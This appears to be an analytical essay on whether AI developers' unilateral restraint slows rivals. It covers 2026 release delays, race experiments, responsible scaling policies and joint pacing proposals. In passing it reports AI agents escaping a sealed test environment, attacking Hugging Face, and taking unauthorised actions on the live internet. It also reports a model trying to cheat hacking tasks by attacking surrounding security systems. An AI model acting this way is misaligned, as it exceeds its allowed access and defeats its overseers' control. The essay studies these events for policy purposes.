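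The clearest result of the delay was commercial. Anthropic entered the market three and a half months after ChatGPT had defined it. It is much harder to say whether the public gained anything. Anthropic's motive is also uncertain. It published its explanation only after the race had begun, when saying it had tried to avoid a race reflected well on the company. As a small company, it may also have lacked the staff and computing power to serve millions of users.

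### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The commercial stakes were far higher by the time Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Two months later, Anthropic itself released the first widely available model of the same class, Fable 5, with safeguards.

OpenAI took somewhat longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. So about three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had internal models that could do part of what had worried Anthropic. On 3 September, 149 days after the announcement, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. That rating is for models that can, largely unaided, discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, which is close to Anthropic's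 description of Mythos Preview. The five-month gap is approximate because each company rates its own models. OpenAI rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, but that model may have matched Mythos Preview on some tasks.

OpenAI also released Astra in stages, starting with selected businesses so they could fix their vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to Mythos's restricted release. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or it may have made the same choice because it faced the same danger.

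The main benefit of the delay was a head start for defenders. According to Anthropic, the model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in widely used operating systems and browsers. That figure overstates the protection, because a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found.

The restriction did not hold completely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the risk report Anthropic published in August, a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview without restrictions. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk to be low.

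Restricting who can use a model also does nothing about what the model might do on its own. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argued in April that policymakers should view the model mainly as a loss-of-control risk, not as a tool for criminals. This argument gained some support on 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic also kept from the general public, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

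Another drawback of announcing a model while withholding it is that rivals learn what they could achieve. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that showing what is possible and profitable drives investment in AI. He added that companies push harder when they are behind, and that he saw this particularly in OpenAI. The announcement also warned software companies to fix their products, so Anthropic could hardly have helped defenders without also informing competitors.

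### Astra, August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown is the best-documented of the four cases, because both leading companies published their reasoning within days of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and pauses work on it that does not meet new security rules |
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report says that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
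| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it had paused some tests and training of its own |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |

OpenAI slowed down because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which did not involve Astra, and because of Astra's own test results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached its conclusion about those results the night before the announcement. The pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems better and extended its monitoring. OpenAI wrote that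 the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Anthropic, by contrast, did not slow development broadly, even though it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company described it as one of many exploratory versions never meant for release, and that staff used it heavily for coding and other work. Keeping Model 2 from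 customers therefore did little to slow Anthropic's own research.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by then. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had interrupted some of their training after similar accidents, although only OpenAI reported holding back its largest run. Anthropic had not yet disclosed its pause on 18 August, so an observer then would have concluded, partly wrongly, that only OpenAI was pausing.

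Other disclosures in the same risk report also make Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were sufficient look weaker. Filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This gap does not prove that Anthropic should have stopped training, but a company that cites its safeguards as the reason for continuing needs to know that they are running.

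### What competitors shipped during the slowdown

Anthropic's main release in these weeks was Fable 5.1, which became available to all customers on 1 September, two days before Astra. Mythos 5.1, the same model with its full cyber and biological capabilities, went to a limited group (AWS, 2026). Fable 5.1 cost about 25 percent less than Fable 5 for typical work, according to MacRumors (2026). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was also available when Astra appeared. Astra beat both models in a range of tests but not all, according to the Bulgarian news report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in Standart.

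Anthropic had almost certainly planned to release Fable 5.1 before it knew of OpenAI's slowdown. The release came only 25 days after OpenAI's first announcement, and developers usually need months to train and test a model. At most, Anthropic could have moved the date to take advantage of OpenAI's restraint.

The length of OpenAI's delay is unknown too. Astra reached its first customers 27 days after the announcement, but OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released the model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace, which could be due to the slowdown or to older problems. Customers lost little by waiting in any case. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) noted that Astra cost the same as Fable 5 and 5.1, so a close substitute was on sale throughout.

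OpenAI reported that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its engineers gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, with its production safeguards removed, attempted this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. These are large improvements, but some of the work behind them began long before August, and OpenAI does not say how much the pause contributed. It also acknowledged that Astra's limits would block some legitimate defensive work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

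OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in fairly clearly changed Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted it, in July, to begin looking for accidents of its own. The search uncovered three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems, and these led to Anthropic's pauses. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI's slowdown had any effect on Anthropic.

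### Why four cases prove little

In the three cases where a developer was clearly ahead, other developers had something comparable after roughly five to eight months, so the six-month lead in the example of developers A and B is realistic. But A needs to know whether rivals would have moved faster or slower if the leader had released immediately, and these cases don't show that.

We can't measure how OpenAI's slowdown affected Anthropic because we can't observe what Anthropic would have done in August 2026 if OpenAI had carried on as before. Anthropic's conduct fits several explanations about equally well. Suppose developer A holds back and considers two views of its rival B equally likely. In the first, B ignores A's restraint and has a 60 percent chance of releasing within two months. In the second, B slows down a little in response, and the chance is 50 percent. If B then releases within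 two months, A's confidence in the first view should rise only from 50 to 55 percent.

Several other things were pushing both companies towards caution that month. Meta had disclosed a similar break-in, and members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Both companies faced a voluntary government review and were expected to go public soon. OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Any of these could have slowed a company even if it ignored its rival.

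Most of the evidence about the companies' motives also comes from the companies themselves. A developer that is about to sell shares wants to look careful to regulators and confident to investors, and both OpenAI's account and Anthropic's served those purposes. In its risk report, Anthropic concluded that its frontier work passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz saw some merit in its arguments but pointed out that Anthropic cannot be objective about this. Statements that damage the speaker deserve more weight. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that it found its own accidents only after a rival had disclosed one, so that admission is among the better evidence from the episode.

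The choice of cases creates a further bias. These four are well known because the developers announced or later described what they had done. If a company quietly shelved a model and its rivals never built one like it, outsiders would probably not hear of either decision. The best examples of successful restraint are therefore the most likely to be missing.

### Evidence that would be better

The simplest improvement is to write predictions down before the decision. Before A announces its choice, forecasters could give two sets of dates for B's next release, one assuming A releases and one assuming A withholds. The difference between them is an estimate of how A's choice affects B, made before anyone has a decision to defend. If A withholds, only the predictions for that case can be checked against events. But if the forecasters have done well on many similar questions, there is some reason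 to trust their other predictions too.

The same record would help interpret events like those of August. If forecasters in July had given an 80 percent chance that Anthropic's next model would arrive between mid-August and mid-October, its release on 1 September would not have been a sign that Anthropic had sped up. A release well outside that range would have shown that something had changed, but not what it was.

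Forecasters could still confuse the effect of A's choice with the effect of the evidence behind it. If A withholds its model because of alarming test results, B may soon get similar results and slow down for that reason. A forecaster who hears that A is withholding its model may therefore predict a later release by B, even if A's choice has no influence on B. One remedy is to give forecasters A's test results first. Another is for A to choose by lottery between two release dates that it considers equally acceptable. Any difference in B's response between the two dates would then be due to the date itself or to chance.

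With so few releases, it is hard to distinguish the effect of restraint from chance. Suppose the dates of rivals' releases typically differ from forecasts by two months, and restraint shifts them by one month on average. A study would need about 63 cases of restraint and 63 of release to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift at the usual standard of statistical significance. Frontier developers will not produce that many soon. Researchers could learn more about a single case from internal documents, especially launch plans and training schedules that a rival wrote before it learned of A's decision. Historians know when Germany gave up on its bomb partly from reading German records.

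### People in a simulated race

Laboratory experiments avoid the shortage of cases, but the decisions in them are much simpler. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps, and then saw what the other had chosen. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine.

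Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 points, while the opponent earned 0.6. Two Unsafe players earned 2 points each, and two Safe players earned 1 each. The player who was ahead at the end won a much larger prize of 100 points (worth £2), which tied players shared. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

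The rules make a narrow lead very valuable. The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Player chooses Unsafe once, opponent never | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once against a Safe opponent wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even at the highest maximum. If both players keep trying to get slightly ahead this way, they end up in the last column. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team also gains by being slightly less safe than its closest rival.

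Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The maximum may have mattered so little partly because, as the table shows, the first Unsafe choice is tempting at every level.

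The higher rate in the 10 percent group is weaker evidence than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The groups did not differ significantly in analyses that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The opponent's previous choice mattered more. When the opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

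The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After rounds where both players chose Safe, each step by which a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was just statistically significant in the analysis that included players' first-round choices, but not in the one that excluded them. After rounds where the player chose Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, a player's position had no clear effect.

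Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment shows how people behaved under competition but not whether competition made them act less safely.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including the two researchers behind the human experiment, had language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. The human average was 56 percent.

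Players with similar averages could still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns. People's races covered all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. The best predictor of choices was the opponent's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. Nothing predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well, even though its average was similar to people's.

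In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. Adding a description of the company's executive as fond of risk to the instructions reversed this pattern. GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

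Such models may also understand the game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested this mainly on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race from its history only 37 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, it played Unsafe 61 percent of the time, up from 52 percent. The stronger models may understand the game better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

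### From players to companies

The human experiment is the most direct evidence on the fixed-rival assumption. Participants tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe and Safe with Safe, although Unsafe gave a higher payoff in any single round whatever the opponent did. If companies respond similarly, A's restraint would make B's restraint more likely but not certain. The GPT-2 case is consistent with this, since some groups followed OpenAI's example and one did not.

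Participants in the experiment saw their opponent's choice immediately after every round, but an AI company may learn what its rival did only weeks later, as with Anthropic's pauses in August, or never. The participants also could not talk to each other, whereas Leahy changed his mind about publishing his model after a series of conversations. A company's decisions also involve boards, investors and staff who may disagree, and far more than £2 is at stake.

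The experiment also differed in who bore the risk. A setback hurt only the winner, so a player who lost, even narrowly, faced no danger. A catastrophe caused by B's model could harm A and everyone else. A company therefore has more to fear from its rival's carelessness than any participant did, and it bears only part of the harm its own carelessness causes.

The language models resemble a company's board even less, and their rates of Unsafe play are not evidence of how often companies cut corners. GPT-5.4-nano and the human participants were about equally cautious on average, but only the humans responded clearly to what their opponent had done. A rival's general reputation for caution may therefore be of little help to A in predicting how that rival would respond if A held back.

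## Promises that depend on what rivals do

In the race experiment, players could respond only to what their opponents had already done. Companies can also announce in advance what they will do. If developer A announces a rule for its releases and developer B believes it, B can plan around that rule. If A instead decides case by case, B has to guess, and may release its own model for fear of a release that A was never going to make.

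### Why a rule can do better than good judgement

Suppose A can see what B does before A acts. A could make an unconditional promise to hold back no matter what B does, or a conditional promise to hold back if B holds back and release if B releases. The table gives B's best reply to each promise in the three earlier games, with A's payoff in brackets.

| Game | A promises unconditionally | A promises conditionally | What A would later be tempted to do |
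|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | B releases (1) | B holds back (3) | Release although B held back |
| Assurance game | B holds back (3) | B holds back (3) | Nothing different |
| Chicken | B releases (1) | B holds back (3) | Hold back although B released |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if A does whatever looks best at the time, both developers release and get 2 each. If A gives up that freedom and commits to doing whatever B does, A gets 3, because B can no longer release alone and has to choose between 3 for joint restraint and 2 for joint release.

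The temptations in the last column can make a promise hard to trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would earn 4 by releasing once B has held back, so B has to trust A not to release. In chicken, B has to believe that A would release if B did, even though this would cut A's payoff from 1 to 0 and make a disaster likely. A developer that cares about the public has even less reason to carry out that threat. In the assurance game, A would want to keep its word anyway, so the promise helps only by removing B's doubts.

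### What a revisable promise is worth

Let k be B's estimate of the chance that A keeps its promise after B holds back in the prisoner's dilemma. B then expects a payoff of 3k + 1 × (1 − k), or 1 + 2k, from holding back. It expects 2 from releasing, because A would release as well. B therefore holds back only if k is above one half.

If A can rewrite its promise without penalty, B should put k near zero, because A gains a point by rewriting it once B has held back. The promise changes B's conduct only if A would lose more than that point by breaking it, through fines, lawsuits, departing staff or lost trust. If releasing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, that loss would have to exceed 7 points. So AI companies' promises become harder to believe as the market grows, unless the penalties grow too.

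A notice period would make holding back much less risky for B. If A had to announce any change six months before acting on it, B could restart its own work in the meantime. Anthropic's safety policy has no such period. The company commits to publishing a new version on or before the date it takes effect, so a change can apply on the day rivals first read it.

### Assurance contracts and their triggers

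If A has several rivals, it can use an assurance contract, in which each company's promise binds it only if enough others sign. A company that signs therefore does not risk holding back alone. Some fundraisers work the same way, taking donors' money only if the total reaches a target.

Suppose five developers are each 80 percent likely to sign the contract, independently of one another. If all five must sign, the contract takes effect 33 percent of the time. If four are enough, it takes effect 74 percent of the time, but each company would then like to be the one that stays out and takes the others' customers. Requiring all five removes that temptation, because one refusal cancels the contract, but it also lets the most reluctant company block it.

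Informal promises can fail even when everyone is sincere. If two rivals each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. Someone has to set a date or define what counts as the other side slowing down.

The three kinds of promise require different information. A can make an unconditional promise without knowing anything about B, but B must be able to see that A is keeping it. With a conditional promise, each must be able to observe the other. An assurance contract also needs someone to count the signatures and later judge whether the signatories are complying.

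A conditional promise also needs a trigger that both sides can check, such as whether B has started a training run above a stated size. Whether B's safeguards are "adequate" would be a poor trigger because it is a matter of opinion. Even a measurable trigger can go off by mistake. Suppose B is holding back, but each quarter there is a 10 percent chance that A wrongly concludes otherwise. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 57 percent. If A resumed only after two alarms in a row, the chance of a mistaken resumption would fall to about 6 percent, but A would respond to a real violation one quarter later.

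### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, requiring stronger safeguards as AI capabilities rose, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. The exception for competitors was narrow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic's own AI could help in the defence.

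The second version, of October 2024, had a much broader exception, which no longer required the other developer to be malicious. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

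Anthropic dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. At higher capability levels, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. The new policy makes this an industry recommendation.

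When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said it had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. Its central argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

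Williams and Freund point out that the change also reversed the default. Anthropic used to commit to strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now commits to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because it now keeps the weaker safeguards in cases where the old policy would have kept the strong ones.

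### The three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
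| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

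A model meets the demanding standard of "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has about doubled, probably because AI is automating the research. A model that was dangerous only because it could break into computer systems would not trigger either of the two promises to delay.

Suppose developer A is in Anthropic's position, with a highly capable model and a careless rival, B, six months behind. A is probably not "in the lead", because B will have such a model soon. A's competitors do not all have strong safety measures, because B does not. A has therefore not promised to delay in the situation where the decision is hardest.

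Anthropic acknowledges that these commitments are limited and that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Since April it has also said that it might pause in other cases, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high but proceeds partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Outsiders can criticise what it publishes, but B cannot learn from it what A will do.

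The promise to match careful competitors could have more influence. If every competitor near the frontier adopted strong safeguards and published the evidence, Anthropic would have to match them or delay. But one careless competitor would cancel the promise, just as one refusal cancels an assurance contract that everyone must sign.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may reduce its safeguard requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer creates or releases a model that has that capability at a high or critical level and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's,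 and share information to support its claim that they are.

These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's old footnote, and other companies would at least learn from the announcement that something had changed. But requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than a careless rival doesn't require much. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40 percent, this condition alone would let OpenAI go down to 41 percent. Preventing such a drop depends mostly on the requirement about overall risk, which involves the same difficult judgements about marginal risk as the choice of baseline.

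In the 2025 wording of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It therefore presents these safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and says that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It specifies no trigger or procedure, so a rival that wanted Google DeepMind to hold back could not tell what it would have to do in return.

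The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a different test. A company that signs may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the serious risks from that model are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market. The test does not mention how careful competitors are, but each company describes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could try to include competitors' behavior in those criteria. A signatory can't rewrite the code by itself, so a promise under the code is harder to revise than a company's own policy.

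Anthropic's original policy influenced the company's rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic since 2023, and describe the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. These companies copied the practice of having a policy, but this does not show that any of them held back a model because Anthropic had promised to.

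### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length on the day it appeared. He had helped devise such policies in 2023, and said a voluntary pause had never been one of their main purposes. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. Early proposals for these policies had included escape clauses in case less careful developers rushed ahead.

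Karnofsky also thought that the old commitments distorted Anthropic's judgement. If Anthropic had admitted that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to protect the model against state-backed thieves, which he thought it could not do within about two years without pausing or slowing drastically. Its staff therefore had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He accepted that a unilateral pause might sometimes be right, but doubted that anyone could specify the circumstances well enough in advance to promise one.

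Karnofsky also rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry, because he believed that some companies not far behind the frontier would see another's pause as an opportunity. In the prisoner's dilemma, B prefers joint restraint to joint release. If B valued joint restraint at 1.5 instead of 3, a conditional promise from A wouldn't stop B from releasing. Karnofsky did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check this claim. He regarded the appendix on competitors mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, and expected it to do little good or harm.

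In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that it had still broken promises people relied on, which would make it harder to trust Anthropic later and harder to build trust between companies and governments. According to Williams and Freund, many people had understood the pause commitment as binding even though it had an escape clause, and Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

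Williams and Freund were also rather negative about the change at first, because they feared that it would make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They later became more positive, partly because they thought it better to be honest than to leave in place a commitment that Anthropic would not follow, and partly because the company would now publish regular reports on its overall risk.

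They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under the old policy. If competitors thought the same, k was already low and the promise did little to restrain them. The loss may be greater for Anthropic's next promise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, B would release if its trust fell from 60 to 45 percent.

Both sides worry about letting the least careful developer set the standard. Anthropic fears that such a developer would lead the field if careful companies stopped. Its critics answer that a careful company that refuses to fall behind has to match the careless one's speed, so the careless company sets the pace either way. The critics are right about speed, so Anthropic has to argue that its presence makes the race safer in other ways. The replaceability argument already depends on that claim about safety-minded developers. Karnofsky's points about bad triggers and impossible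 requirements are good reasons to replace a badly designed rule, but weaker reasons to have no rule about delay when a rival is close and careless.

### The calls for joint restraint

In 2026, several company leaders, including Hassabis and Amodei at Davos in January, said they would accept restraint if others joined them. Anthropic's June essay, which SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned against pausing alone and listed what a joint pause would need. According to Fortune (2026), several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that the developers would need rules for starting and ending the pause, and someone to oversee it. These are the main parts of an assurance contract, but Anthropic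 left the details for later research.

OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objected that research on verification would not solve the main problem, because people often know what an international institution should do and the hard part is getting rival states to commit to it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine.

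The software blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* repeats an objection its author made in June, that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival would always refuse. This is the veto problem again, and a company that did not want to slow down could exploit it by setting impossible conditions. But a company that sincerely wanted joint restraint would also make its promise conditional if it feared falling behind by slowing down alone. Whether a company does the preparatory work, such as letting others verify its conduct, is better evidence of its motives than the conditions it sets.

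The July petition by AI companies' employees was called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he was persuaded by AI's growing contribution to its own development and by OpenAI's agents' attack on Hugging Face. He estimated that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

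He proposed three steps:

1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments, above all China, while keeping export controls on chips.

Amodei suggested that international limits might include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which he compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. Infobae observed that Anthropic had committed only to the evaluators, and that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. Starting with evaluators still makes sense, because a conditional promise about pace is worth little until rivals can see whether a company is keeping it. Evaluators who may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control could provide some of that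 evidence.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators similar access at OpenAI (Anderson Morris, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*). Both companies could begin giving evaluators this access without waiting for the others.

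### The replies

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies are already free to slow down. He is right that no law forces a company to develop at full speed, and OpenAI had interrupted some of its training in August without asking anyone's permission. But being free to hold back does not by itself solve a prisoner's dilemma. Sacks's reply works better against a company that could slow down without serious harm to its position and uses its rivals as an excuse.

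Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, objected that China will not pause. Even if he is right, American companies could use part of their lead to pause. With an eight-month lead, for example, they could pause together for three months and remain five months ahead. This would be a mistake if the pause produced no useful safety work, or if the true lead were shorter than they believed. Bessent also treats China's conduct as fixed, but the third step is meant to change it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed a small step in that direction, the White House's efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit development, but it could give each side some evidence about the other's accidents.

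Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax" and attacked the companies' efforts to slow development (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

Other critics were more worried about who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning this one and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that rules only rich companies could afford to follow would protect Anthropic from newcomers. These objections are reasons to have a public body decide the pace and to exempt companies too small to build frontier models, but they don't show that slowing down is wrong.

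### The antitrust problem

The second step could violate American competition law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety.

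Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He did not name Anthropic. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law lets companies coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

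Part of this disagreement is about what the companies would discuss. They could share information about attacks or testing methods without producing less, but to change the race they would have to agree to delay their next models, which would mean producing less.

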